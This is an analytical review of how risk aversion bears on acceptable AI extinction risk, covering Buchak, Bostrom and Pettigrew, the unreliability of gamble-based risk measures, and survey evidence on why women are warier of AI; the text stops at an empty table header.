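In Charles I. Jones's models, people are cautious only because extra consumption is worth less to them the more they already consume. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017) argues in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* that it is also rational to weight bad outcomes by more than their probability, and that we should often do so when we choose for others.

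Her example is a person deciding whether to leave a dull job, with a utility of 4, for a start-up.

| Outcome of the start-up | Utility | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| It fails | 1 | 20% |
| Moderate success | 4 | 50% |
| Great success | 6 | 29% |
| Amazing success | 7 | 1% |

The expected utility of the start-up is 4.01, so someone who maximises expected utility should just about join. Buchak builds the total up in steps. The person is sure of at least 1, has an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least 2 more than that, and a 1% chance of a final 1. She then replaces each chance p with a weight r(p), which expresses how much the person cares about gains that only some outcomes bring. If r(p) = p², the start-up is worth

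1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.1

and the person should stay put. Buchak calls this risk-weighted expected utility. It permits the preferences in Allais's pair of choices, which expected utility rules out.

In the tenfold illustration, survival is the uncertain gain, so the same weighting squares its probability. This roughly halves the acceptable chance of extinction, to 15% with γ = 1, 7% with γ = 2 and 4% with γ = 3.

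Buchak's argument about choosing for others starts with an acquaintance's sore shoulder, which is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonising. Ice would help a pulled muscle a little and do nothing for a spasm. You might reasonably choose heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for someone whose attitude to risk you don't know. In general, she thinks we should assume that other people have the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless we know otherwise. Learning that most people would take the risk is not enough to drop that assumption if a sizeable minority would refuse.

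Buchak uses this principle to argue about how societies should distribute benefits. She imagines people choosing a society without knowing what place they will have in it, and concludes that they would give extra weight to the worst off. The principle also clearly applies to AI, because a government that permits a dangerous system takes a risk on behalf of people with very different attitudes to risk. On Buchak's view, majority support would not be enough to justify permitting the system.

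In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) doubt that other people's risk attitudes should count in this way. They imagine two policies that affect only Ann and Bob.

| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy, Ann gets | small benefit | small benefit | small benefit |
| First policy, Bob gets | large benefit | nothing | nothing |
| Second policy, Ann gets | large benefit | nothing | small benefit |
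| Second policy, Bob gets | small benefit | small benefit | nothing |

Ann and Bob can both prefer the first policy with risk attitudes that Buchak considers rational. Ann likes the certainty of a small benefit, and Bob prefers a 1% chance of something large to a 2% chance of something small. Yet in every column the two policies provide the same benefits and differ only in who gets them, so an impartial government has no reason to favour either. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh take this as a reason to deny that people's preferences about risk show what is in their interest. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel raises the related problem that Buchak's method can recommend choices that go against everyone's preferences, and even choices that guarantee a worse distribution.

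Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also suggest a simpler explanation of cases like the sore shoulder: we should not expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This would explain why it is fine to give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, even if the friend is risk averse. But this duty could also count against imposing a dangerous AI on the public, regardless of how risk averse people are.

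### Arguments for taking the gamble

Governments make thousands of decisions, and good luck in some usually offsets bad luck in others. Suppose a government chooses a thousand times between a sure gain of $40 million and an even chance of $100 million. If the results are independent, taking the sure gain every time will almost certainly leave the country about $10 billion poorer than taking the gamble every time. This is a powerful argument for maximising expected value in ordinary public decisions. The economist John Harsanyi gave a moral argument for a similar rule. He reasoned that someone with an equal chance of being anyone in society would choose the policy with the highest expected utility, which is also the one with the highest average utility.

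Extinction can happen only once, so later decisions cannot make up for it. The answer also depends on what the government is maximising. If it maximises expected consumption, it should accept a 90% chance that everyone dies in exchange for a 10% chance that everyone becomes ten times richer, because expected consumption stays the same. Hardly anyone would defend that choice. If it maximises expected welfare instead, it reaches the limits in the first table, which already come from maximising expected utility. Harsanyi's argument therefore conflicts with Buchak's extra caution but not with Charles I. Jones's.

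A second argument for disregarding risk comes from Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind's 1970 paper, *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions*. Foldes and Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, summarise the result as showing that, under certain conditions, the social cost of a public project's risk shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Suppose a dam has an even chance of gaining $300 million or losing $100 million. If a million taxpayers share the gamble equally, each gains $300 or loses $100. Someone with $100,000 and a γ of 2 would pay only about 40 cents to avoid that risk, or about $400,000 in total if all the taxpayers are like this. With 100 million taxpayers, the total falls to about $4,000. The dam's average gain is $100 million, so the government can ignore the risk.

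According to *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, the theorem requires that a project's results be independent of the rest of the economy and that many people share them. Some risks from AI could meet these conditions. If AI raised half of all incomes by 40% and lowered the rest by 20%, taxes and benefits could in principle give everybody the average gain of 10%. A person with a γ of 3 who would refuse this gamble alone would accept it if the results were shared.

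Extinction fails both conditions. A loss of $100 million becomes $1 each when 100 million people share it, but a 5% chance that everyone dies is a 5% chance for each person, however many people there are. A larger population only raises the expected number of deaths. The loss from a collapse that halves everyone's consumption can't be spread either, since nobody would have a surplus to share.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) challenges the idea that refusing AI is safe. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, might cure most of what kills them. He considers only the interests of people alive today.

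His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If the technology succeeds and everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, remaining life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. On these assumptions, a risk of up to 97% is worth taking.

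That number depends on counting every year of a very long life in full. If each future year counts for 3% less than the one before, a rate Bostrom uses in other calculations, the limit in this simple choice falls to about 44%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33% without any discounting.

Bostrom also allows for mild risk aversion about length of life, using a γ of 0.26 from health economics. This lowers the 97% limit only to about 93%, and it implies that people should accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling their remaining years. He observes that few people would take that bet at a 50% chance of death. Many would probably refuse it at 40% too, so his risk-averse version may still allow more risk than much of the public would accept.

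In his models, it is often best to wait when waiting makes AI safer, though seldom for long. In many cases the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers learn fastest once they have the real system to test. But the models exaggerate the harm of a short pause because they assume a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times the rate implied by 170,000 deaths a day worldwide.

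Bostrom's strongest point against a cautious public policy is that the old and the seriously ill have little to lose from a failed launch and may die during a delay. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as Buchak recommends, could therefore favour moving faster, even though giving extra weight to the worst outcomes favours moving slower. But Bostrom's calculation omits much of what people want. One reader of the paper's forum version points out that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom warns at the start of that version that deciding on the best timing overall would require considering other factors, including the effect on future generations.

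### When risk aversion favours extinction

Risk aversion leads people to avoid the worst outcome, and extinction may not be the worst. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines four futures and uses Buchak's theory with r(p) = p^1.5. Someone this cautious would prefer a sure 36 units of something good to an even chance of 100. The last column of the table shows each future's weight under this formula.

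| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight for a risk-averse person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| A long mediocre or shorter happy future | 10¹¹ | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| A billion miserable years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Pettigrew assumes that a happy future is a hundred times more likely than a miserable one, so expected utility strongly favours preventing extinction. But the risk-averse person gives the miserable future almost five times the weight of the happy one. Making human survival more likely makes both futures more likely, and for this person the added chance of misery outweighs the added chance of happiness. They should therefore prefer to give money to a charity that works for a peaceful end to humanity.

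Pettigrew extends the argument to people who are not risk averse. He thinks the leader of a roped group of eight hikers should turn back from a dangerous climb if three of them would rather not risk it. Similarly, he argues that when a choice might harm others, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the cautious ones. This rule is milder than Buchak's because a tiny minority could not veto a decision. For example, a government may build nuclear power stations if the vast majority think the benefits outweigh the dangers. But most people are risk averse, so he thinks the rule could still favour hastening extinction. He is agnostic about whether to accept that conclusion or reject one of the assumptions behind it, such as measuring the value of a future by its total pleasure and pain.

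Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that reducing the chance of misery directly would be better than hastening extinction. Preventing permanent tyranny, for instance, shifts probability from miserable futures to good ones, which is an improvement at any level of risk aversion. Realistic ways of ending humanity, such as war or uncontrolled AI, could also leave survivors in a terrible world. They also object that our choices affect which people will exist and how those people will feel about risk. Suppose having a child now means a risky life for a cautious person, while waiting means a safe life for a different, bolder person. If we go by the attitude of whichever child we have, each choice turns out to be wrong once we have made it.

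The result also depends on what makes a future good. If art, science and other achievements add value beyond the pleasure they give, and this extra value makes the happy future more than two and a half times as good, the person in the table should prefer to prevent extinction.

The practical reply about reducing misery is the most convincing of these because it holds even if Pettigrew is right about values and risk. His argument still shows that risk aversion alone does not imply that the public should refuse AI. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship more than extinction should judge AI mainly by whether it makes dictatorship more likely. Refusal may also seem the larger gamble to someone who thinks humanity is heading for disaster without AI.

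### Whether money gambles are the right guide

YouGov's coin flip cannot be used to estimate the γ in Charles I. Jones's models. A respondent who takes the $50,000 could have a γ of 0.8 or 15, depending on what they count as wealth. In the tenfold illustration, someone with a γ of 0.8 would accept up to a 33% chance of extinction, while someone with a γ of 15 would accept up to 1%. Smaller gambles don't solve the problem, because Rabin's theorem shows that extrapolating from them implies people would refuse absurdly favorable large gambles. People also take sure sums because they like certainty or fear regret, and neither motive determines how much they would enjoy being ten times richer.

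Buchak's theory offers another explanation for the same answer. A person who values every dollar equally would still take the $50,000 if they gave less than 5% weight to an even chance of winning. For example, if the weight they give a probability p is r(p) = p^4.4, they should accept up to a 19% chance of extinction in exchange for tenfold consumption.

The limits also depend on how much people value staying alive, which gambles over money do not measure. With γ = 2, the acceptable risk in the tenfold illustration is 23% if a year of life is worth three times yearly consumption and 7% if it is worth twelve times. This difference is almost as large as the one between γ = 1 and γ = 3.

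We also can't assume that people feel the same about risks to money and risks to life. Buchak leaves open whether we need to know a person's attitude to risk in general, in the relevant area of life, or in the particular choice. Weber, Blais and Betz found that people take risks in one area and avoid them in another, which is a reason to want a more specific measure than a coin flip. Using a γ from money gambles in Bostrom's formula could also produce absurd results. With γ = 2, immediate death becomes infinitely bad, so nobody should accept any chance of it for any number of extra years, yet people accept small risks of death whenever they drive.

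Kowalczyk and Venkatesh make an exception for elected representatives, who may have reason to respect voters' attitudes to risk even if those attitudes are a poor guide to voters' interests. But a representative who wanted to respect voters' attitudes to AI risk would learn more by asking about AI, or about risks of death, than by asking about gambles involving $50,000. An argument for spending more on safety can start from what people would pay for a small reduction in their chance of dying, so it doesn't require an estimate of how they feel about gambling.

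## Whether gamble choices reveal a lasting attitude

Gamble choices may help predict which people will be wary of AI, even if they are a poor guide to how much risk a government should accept. To do so, they must reflect something lasting about the person. Someone who takes the sure sum today should usually take it again next year, look cautious on other tests and take fewer risks in ordinary life. Gamble choices do badly on all three criteria, and researchers disagree about why.

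### The same person on different tests

*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) reports the most thorough comparison of risk measures in a single group of people. In Basel or Berlin, 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 spent a day completing 39 measures of three kinds. The first was self-ratings, including the general risk question and similar questions about money, health and driving. The second was tasks, most of them for real money. These included choice lists, lotteries and games, such as pumping up a simulated balloon that earns more with each pump but pays nothing if it bursts. The third was questions about how much people smoked, drank, gambled or did other risky things.

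*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later pooled 358 measures of the same three kinds from long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents. The table shows the average correlations in both studies. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rank people in exactly the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

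| Measures compared | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings with other self-ratings | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Risky activities with other risky activities | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Tasks with other tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Self-ratings with risky activities | 0.13 | about 0.1 or less |
| Self-ratings with tasks | 0.06 | about 0.1 or less |
| Tasks with risky activities | 0.03 | about 0.1 or less |

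These numbers are low even for two tasks that both involve gambling for money. Frey and colleagues also ranked everyone from boldest to most cautious on each measure, and people's average ranks on the tasks were close to what random ranking would have produced. In a second paper on the same participants, *The Risk Elicitation Puzzle* (2017), Andreas Pedroni and colleagues focused on six of the tasks. They found little consistency in people's choices, their ranks, or the prospect theory parameters that best fitted each person, partly because people used different strategies in different tasks. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may have no fixed preference to report and may work one out when asked.

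Self-ratings look like a better measure than the tasks. Frey and colleagues found a general factor of risk preference, comparable to general intelligence, that underlies self-ratings and reports of risky activities but has little bearing on the tasks. Ralph Hertwig, one of the researchers, told the German science news service idw that the tasks clearly "don't assess risk preference across situations". The general factor explained only about a fifth of the differences between people's scores. All the factors in the analysis together explained 31%, and the general one accounted for 61% of that.

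Frey and colleagues cite research on impulsivity, a related trait, as evidence that self-ratings agree with each other for reasons beyond people's wish to appear consistent. In that research, people's self-reports correlate at about 0.5 with reports from others who know them, while task scores correlate with others' reports at only about 0.1. If self-reports reflected only self-image, friends and relatives would not agree with them so closely.

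### The same question a year later

Frey and colleagues retested 109 of their participants after six months. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.68 on average for self-ratings, 0.65 for risky activities and 0.46 for tasks. The correlation for the general factor was 0.85. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that is not random error. It was 0.61 for self-ratings, 0.60 for risky activities and only 0.25 for tasks. The tasks were probably more reliable in Basel and Berlin because healthy young adults did them under supervision.

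Suppose YouGov asked the same Americans its coin-flip question again, and the two answers correlated at 0.25. The first time, 72% of those who made a choice took the $50,000. Of that group, 79% would take it again, not much more than the 72% we would expect if the two answers were unrelated. Only 46% of those who chose the coin flip would choose it again.

Self-ratings are most stable in middle age. Bagaïni and colleagues found that they were somewhat less stable than the major personality traits, while tasks were less reliable than every other psychological measure in the comparison, including measures of mood.

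Some of the change in task scores may reflect real changes in risk aversion. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) measured the risk aversion of 2,266 people every day during part of 2020 and found that it moved from day to day along with changes in the number of Covid-19 patients entering hospital. Comparisons of whole survey waves didn't show these changes and made risk aversion look stable. So a steady national average doesn't show that each person's attitude is steady.

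### Behaviour outside the laboratory

Thomas Dohmen and colleagues made the best-known case for the general risk question in *Individual Risk Attitudes* (2011). They used a large German household survey and checked the question against paid gambles offered to a separate representative sample in people's homes. People who rated themselves more willing to take risks chose the gamble more often. Of the several measures compared, the general question was the best all-round predictor of real behaviour, such as holding shares, being self-employed and smoking, although a question about a particular area of life usually predicted behaviour in that area better.

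Gary Charness and colleagues (2020) ran a similar comparison of measures on a representative Dutch panel, with more discouraging results. Laboratory measures of risk attitude were related to how people made other risky financial decisions in the experiment, and simple measures did better than complicated ones. But the measures had no clear relation to the risks the same people took with their savings, health and jobs.

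The figures from Basel and Berlin fall between these two studies. The average correlation of 0.13 between self-ratings and risky activities means that self-ratings explain less than 2% of the variation in those activities. For tasks, the figure is about 0.1%. These averages somewhat understate how well both measures predict risk-taking, because they include pairs that few people would expect to be related, such as a question about investments and a score for drug use. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing 20 Years of Evidence*, which covers 220 studies and 51,932 people, gave the balloon game a fairer test by checking whether scores differ between groups already known to differ in how many risks they take. The average difference was a tenth of a standard deviation, which is close to zero, even though people's scores were fairly stable when they played again (0.54).

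Gamble tasks do sometimes predict behaviour outside the study. Chinese farmers' choices in Liu's paid gambles predicted when they had switched to genetically modified cotton. In Chapman and colleagues' study, Americans who accepted a bet that would lose money on average were also more likely to gamble in their own lives. Both behaviours resemble the tasks, since they put money at risk. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that whether two measures concerned the same area of life explained more of the variation in how well they agreed than anything else they examined.

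Self-descriptions and gamble choices can also point to different overall levels of caution. In a 2024 poll by the survey company Verasight, more Americans called themselves risk-takers than risk-avoiders, yet most Americans took YouGov's $50,000. People who call themselves risk-takers may be thinking of rock climbing or changing jobs, or they may want to sound bold. Crosetto's *External Validity of Risk Elicitation* lists overconfidence, poor self-knowledge and the wish to make a good impression among the reasons why stated risk preferences often fail to match behaviour. Self-ratings can still put people in a useful order. If everybody overstated their boldness by two points out of ten, for example, the order would not change. But we can't use self-ratings to measure what share of the public is risk averse, whereas a gamble with stated payoffs at least shows how many people are on each side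 of its threshold.

### How much could be noise?

Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv argue in *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (2019) that researchers are too quick to conclude from low correlations that two measures have little in common. Random error in either measure pulls the correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

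Suppose risk attitude has a true correlation of 0.3 with another trait, the gamble has a reliability of 0.4, and the measure of the other trait has a reliability of 0.8. The researcher then sees a correlation of 0.3 × √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.17. Squaring the correlations gives the variation that the two traits share, which is really 9% but appears to be about 3%.

Gillen and colleagues address this by measuring the same thing twice in slightly different ways. A student who is careless with one gamble is unlikely to make the same mistake on the next, so whatever the two answers have in common is probably attitude. Gillen and colleagues applied this method to surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology and found that different measures of risk attitude were much more closely related than they had first appeared.

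We can run the formula backwards on the averages above, dividing each observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities.

| | Frey and colleagues, observed | Corrected | Bagaïni and colleagues, observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings with other self-ratings | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Tasks with other tasks | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Self-ratings with tasks | 0.06 | 0.11 | at most about 0.1 | at most about 0.26 |

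The defence works quite well for comparisons between tasks in the pooled surveys, where all the tasks concerned money and may be noisy measures of much the same thing. It works badly for the tasks in Basel and Berlin, which included balloons and card games as well as lotteries, and it does not explain the gap between tasks and self-ratings in either study. Frey and colleagues applied the correction to each pair of measures separately and found that the gap remained.

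The corrected correlation of 0.80 is uncertain because it depends on the reliability of the tasks, for which Bagaïni and colleagues give a plausible range of 0.17 to 0.34. The upper end gives a corrected correlation of 0.59, and the lower end gives 1.18, which is impossible. This is why statisticians advise against correcting measures with a reliability below about 0.7, and hardly any gambling task reaches that. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability accounted for under 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed with each other, which is hard to explain if noise is the main problem.

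### Removing the risk and keeping the arithmetic

Repeating a measure removes only the errors that change from one answer to the next. Someone who misjudges odds the same way every time will still look reliable. Oprea (2024) argues in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* that such systematic mistakes explain much of what economists have taken for attitudes to risk.

Oprea asked people to value sets of 100 boxes. In one set, ten boxes contained $25 each and the other 90 were empty. Under the first payment rule, he opened one box at random and paid out what was inside, so the set was a lottery with a 10% chance of $25. Under the second, he added up the contents of all the boxes and divided by 100, so the same set paid exactly $2.50. He calls the second version a "mirror" of the lottery. Since the mirror has no risk, anyone who values it at anything other than $2.50 is making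 a mistake that can cost them money.

People treated the two versions much alike. They overvalued a mirror worth $2.50 and undervalued one worth $22.50, just as they overvalue a 10% chance of $25 and undervalue a 90% chance. Oprea calculates that this pattern was 97% as strong without risk as with it. Apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong, although nobody could lose anything at the relevant point. People whose valuations of lotteries were furthest from the average payoff also tended to be furthest from it with mirrors (a correlation of 0.68). If the same shortcuts produce both sets of answers, a person who would sell a 90% chance of $25 for $18 may just find it hard to work out what the chance is worth, and may not dislike risk at all.

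In *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues re-analysed the experiment's data and concluded that it had confused people. Three quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong, although each question offered only three answers. Among the remaining quarter, the typical person valued mirrors at exactly what they paid and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. As further evidence of confusion, Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants valued a worse prospect above a better one, for example a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount. In earlier experiments, about 3% did.

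Confusion could produce Oprea's pattern without any shared shortcut. As with Farres and colleagues' lists, careless answers tend to land near the middle of the range, whether or not there is any risk.

Oprea replies that the link between people's lottery and mirror valuations is similarly strong among participants who made no errors in training. He also argues that people who got a question wrong learned from the correction, since their accuracy improved as they went on. These points somewhat weaken the critics' explanation, which relies on people who never understood the mirrors.

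Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested this with new experiments on more than 4,000 people. Participants chose between a sure sum and a chance of $30. The sure sum was $1 more than the gamble's average payoff in half of the choices and $1 less in the other half, so a risk-neutral person would take it half the time. In the riskless copies of these choices, both options paid a fixed amount, but people had to calculate at least one of them. The table shows how often people took the plainly stated sum. A figure well above 50% in the last column means people seemed risk averse even though there was no risk.

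| Experiment and group | Took the stated sum, real risk | Took the stated sum, no risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, no help | 76% | 64% |
| Main experiment, described each option before choosing | 74% | 55% |
| Format close to Oprea's | 78% | 60% |
| Same format, with a reminder that there was no risk | 76% | 53% |
| Same format, no comprehension errors | 81% | 49% |
| Same format, at least one comprehension error | 75% | 58% |

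(The last two rows regroup the people in the two rows above them.)

Without help, people behaved much as Oprea found. But the resemblance weakened whenever the researchers made the absence of risk clearer, and it disappeared among people who had understood the instructions. Those people were, if anything, more cautious when the risk was real. Correcting people's quiz answers did not clear up the misunderstanding. In the main experiment, those who had made an error about the riskless tasks later described 42% of those tasks wrongly, compared with 13% for everyone else.

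The evidence therefore favours the critics on the main point, because most people who take a sure sum over a small gamble are responding to the risk. Complexity still plays some part. In some riskless choices, one amount was stated outright and the other had to be calculated. Among people who described such a choice correctly but still picked the smaller amount, 68% picked the one that was stated outright. Part of the appeal of sure sums may be that they are easy to understand.

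Complexity is an especially weak explanation for YouGov's result. Halving $1 million is easy, and the coin flip is worth $500,000 on average, ten times the sure $50,000. Someone who took the $50,000 because they miscalculated would have to have underestimated the coin flip's average value by at least 90%.

### Confidence in the safe choice

People might suspect it if taking the sure sum were a mistake, so Bernheim and colleagues asked them after each choice how confident they felt about it, on a scale from 0 to 100. People had taken the sure or safer option 78% of the time when their confidence was 50 or higher, but only 43% of the time when it was lower. Taken at face value, this would mean that taking the riskier option was the mistake.

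Bernheim and colleagues question what low confidence in a choice means. They asked 600 new participants to rate eight possible reasons why they had felt less than fully confident. For half of the risky choices, the highest-rated reason was that they could not know what their chosen option would pay. Someone can feel unsure for this reason and still think that gambling was right. Only 22% of the choices had a top-rated reason that suggested the person might have chosen badly, such as not understanding the options or relying on a shortcut.

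Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber, who had used similar confidence questions in earlier research, saw the study before it came out and disagreed with this reading. In *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”* (2026), they repeated the survey with 206 people and again found that not knowing the payoff was the top reason in about half of the cases. In 74% of those cases, people answered a follow-up question by saying that the uncertain payoff had made it hard to tell which choice was best for them, and not merely that they were unsure what they would receive. Enke and Graeber also looked at 948 choices between a sure sum and a gamble that people in another study had faced five times each. People contradicted their own earlier choice more often when the gamble had a wider range of payoffs.

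On this account, risk and difficulty cannot be fully separated, because risk is much of what makes the decision hard. Enke and Graeber suggest that odd patterns in gamble choices may arise because people have an imperfect idea of what they want, rather than from mistakes or unusual tastes. This seems plausible, though their follow-up question offered only two answers, and some people may have picked the one that sounded more thoughtful.

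The two teams disagree about what low confidence means, but neither result suggests that people take the sure sum reluctantly, and most are comfortable with it. However, the results only show how people felt on the day of the survey, and a person can be quite sure of a choice that they would not repeat a year later.

### Using gambles to predict attitudes to technology

How well a gamble can predict someone's view of a technology depends on which of these accounts is right. If noise hides a real trait, researchers should expect weak results from a single gamble and should not read much into them. Suppose the true correlation between risk attitude and support for some technology is 0.3, and the question about support has a reliability of 0.8. The observed correlation would be 0.13 using a gambling task with a reliability of 0.25, and 0.21 using a self-rating with a reliability of 0.61. To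 have an 80% chance of detecting the link at the usual significance level, a survey would need around 435 people with the task but only about 175 with the self-rating. More measurement would solve this problem. By a standard formula, averaging five tasks with independent errors raises the reliability from 0.25 to about 0.63, roughly the same as that of the single self-rating question, which takes a few seconds to answer.

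If tasks and self-ratings measure different things, as Frey and colleagues' results suggest, adding more gambles would not help. Five lotteries would better measure how someone treats lotteries, but that might have little to do with how they feel about a new technology. Researchers would do better to use the general risk question, or to ask about risks that resemble the ones the technology poses. A money gamble might then be a reasonable guide to how people feel about a threat to their income, but not to how they feel about surveillance or war. If Pedroni and colleagues are right that people work out their preferences on the spot, even a good measure of one attitude may not predict another well, because the wording of each question will shape the answer.

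If Oprea is right, the opposite danger is that a survey will find a link for the wrong reason. Someone who is uncomfortable with numbers may take the sure sum because it is simple, and may also be wary of a technology because it is hard to understand. The two answers would then be correlated even if risk attitude affected neither. This is a realistic worry because Frey and colleagues found that people who were better with numbers took more risks in lotteries, though the effect was weak. A survey could check for this by also giving people a riskless copy of the gamble. If the copy predicted support for the technology as well as the gamble did, the link could not be due to risk aversion.

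## Whether risk attitudes predict support for AI

People who are more willing to take risks tend to support AI more, but the link is modest and its cause is unclear. Few surveys have measured both attitudes in the same people. Two of the main ones measured risk attitude with a single question, so their results depend heavily on how well that question measures it.

### A coin flip and the gender gap

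In January 2026, Borwein and colleagues published a study in *PNAS Nexus* of why women are warier of AI than men. It surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians from YouGov's opt-in panel in November 2023 (Hedrih, *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*, 2026). Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38. *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) describes women as "about 11% more likely" to think the risks outweigh the benefits, but the 11% is how much higher women's average score was than men's. Both averages are slightly below the middle of the scale, so neither sex looks especially wary on this question.

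All participants chose between a sure $1,000 and a coin flip for $2,000, and more women than men took the sure sum. The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* reports that women rated AI as riskier than men did only among people who took the $1,000. Men and women who chose the coin flip rated its risk about the same.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that risk aversion explains the gap. If women rated AI as riskier only because more of them are risk averse, men and women who took the sure sum should have agreed, just as the gamblers did. In YouGov's coin-flip poll, American men were 14 percentage points more likely than American women to gamble. A similar difference here could produce the whole 0.49-point gender gap only if people who took the sure sum rated AI's risk 3.5 points higher than gamblers of the same sex did, which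 is about seven times the gap.

So something else probably separates the cautious women from the cautious men. The women may be more risk averse, but the question can't show whether they are. Its two options have the same expected value, so it groups slightly cautious people with very cautious ones. For many people, the two options are also almost equally attractive. Someone with a γ of 1 and $100,000 of other wealth values the coin flip at about $995, so choosing it over the sure $1,000 costs them the equivalent of $5. A mild liking for bets, or a moment's carelessness, is enough to make that person choose the coin flip.

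The agreement between male and female gamblers is also uncertain. If respondents gambled at the same rate as in YouGov's poll, about 750 did so, mostly men. If their ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, the margin of error on the difference between the sexes would be about 0.4 points, nearly as large as the gap that supposedly vanished.

Women may also expect worse results from AI. In the same month, the same team asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians what happens when a company adopts generative AI. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) groups the respondents by their answers. The largest group (37.5%) expected AI to replace workers' skills, reduce wages and hiring, and leave consumers with worse products at higher prices. The next largest (33.5%) mostly expected it to make workers better at their jobs.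 Women were more likely than men to be in the pessimistic group and less likely to be in the optimistic one, even after accounting for age, education and income. This difference in expectations could make women warier of AI than men even if both were risk-neutral.

Job exposure is the other explanation that Borwein and colleagues favour. Women without degrees often do clerical and service work that AI could disrupt, and people without degrees rated AI as riskier. But education is only a rough measure of exposure. Graduates also earn more and may know more about AI, so their lower risk ratings might have little to do with how safe their jobs are. Even among graduates, women saw more risk than men.

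There is a similar gap in AI use. Euronews (2026) cites research showing that women adopt AI tools at a rate 25% lower than men. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) compares men and women who share a particular concern about AI. Among people concerned about its effect on mental health, 24% of men and 12% of women used generative AI frequently. The figures were 13% and 10% among people concerned about job losses, and almost equal among those concerned about the loss of human agency. This variation suggests that women don't simply react more strongly than men to any risk, because the gap should then be about the same size whatever the concern.

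### What changing the odds can show

Borwein and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment. Participants read about a company considering generative AI, and the team varied the stated chance that adopting it would create more jobs than it destroyed, from 100% down to 30%. At 100%, men and women supported adoption almost equally. At 30%, support averaged 2.63 on a five-point scale among women and 2.98 among men. Women's support for government intervention also rose as the odds worsened, while men's barely changed, according to ScienceBlog.

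The team describes the experiment as a way to establish a causal link between risk and attitudes to AI. Participants saw randomly assigned odds, so the experiment does show that the odds affect support, and that the effect is larger for women. But changing the odds also changes the expected outcome, so a risk-neutral person should respond to them too. Suppose the company gains ten jobs if things go well and loses ten if they go badly. The average result is a gain of ten jobs when the chance of success is 100% and a loss of four when it is 30%, so we would expect anyone who cares about jobs to become less supportive as the odds worsen.

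Magistro told Northeastern Global News that "it really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty", because the gap between women and men disappears when the gain is certain. But a guarantee also rules out the bad outcome, so differing views of how bad it would be no longer matter, for example if women imagine larger job losses than men do or expect the losses to fall on people like them.

Testing odds between the two extremes would help separate these explanations. In the example, the result is most uncertain at 50% and equally uncertain at 70% and 30%. If women dislike the spread of outcomes more than men do, the gap between women and men should be as wide at 70% as at 30%. If women react more strongly to the average result, the gap should keep widening as the odds get worse. The table shows both patterns, scaled to match the observed gap of 0.35 points at 30% and assuming that people's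 dislike of spread is proportional to the variance.

| Chance of a net gain | Average change in jobs | Standard deviation | Gender gap if women dislike spread more | Gender gap if women react more to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | +4 | 9.2 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 30% | −4 | 9.2 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

### An experiment with a fixed average

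A cleaner test would vary the spread of outcomes while keeping the average the same. Researchers could describe a company with 1,000 workers that is considering adopting AI, and randomly give each participant one of four forecasts.

| Forecast | Change in jobs if it goes badly (50%) | Change in jobs if it goes well (50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
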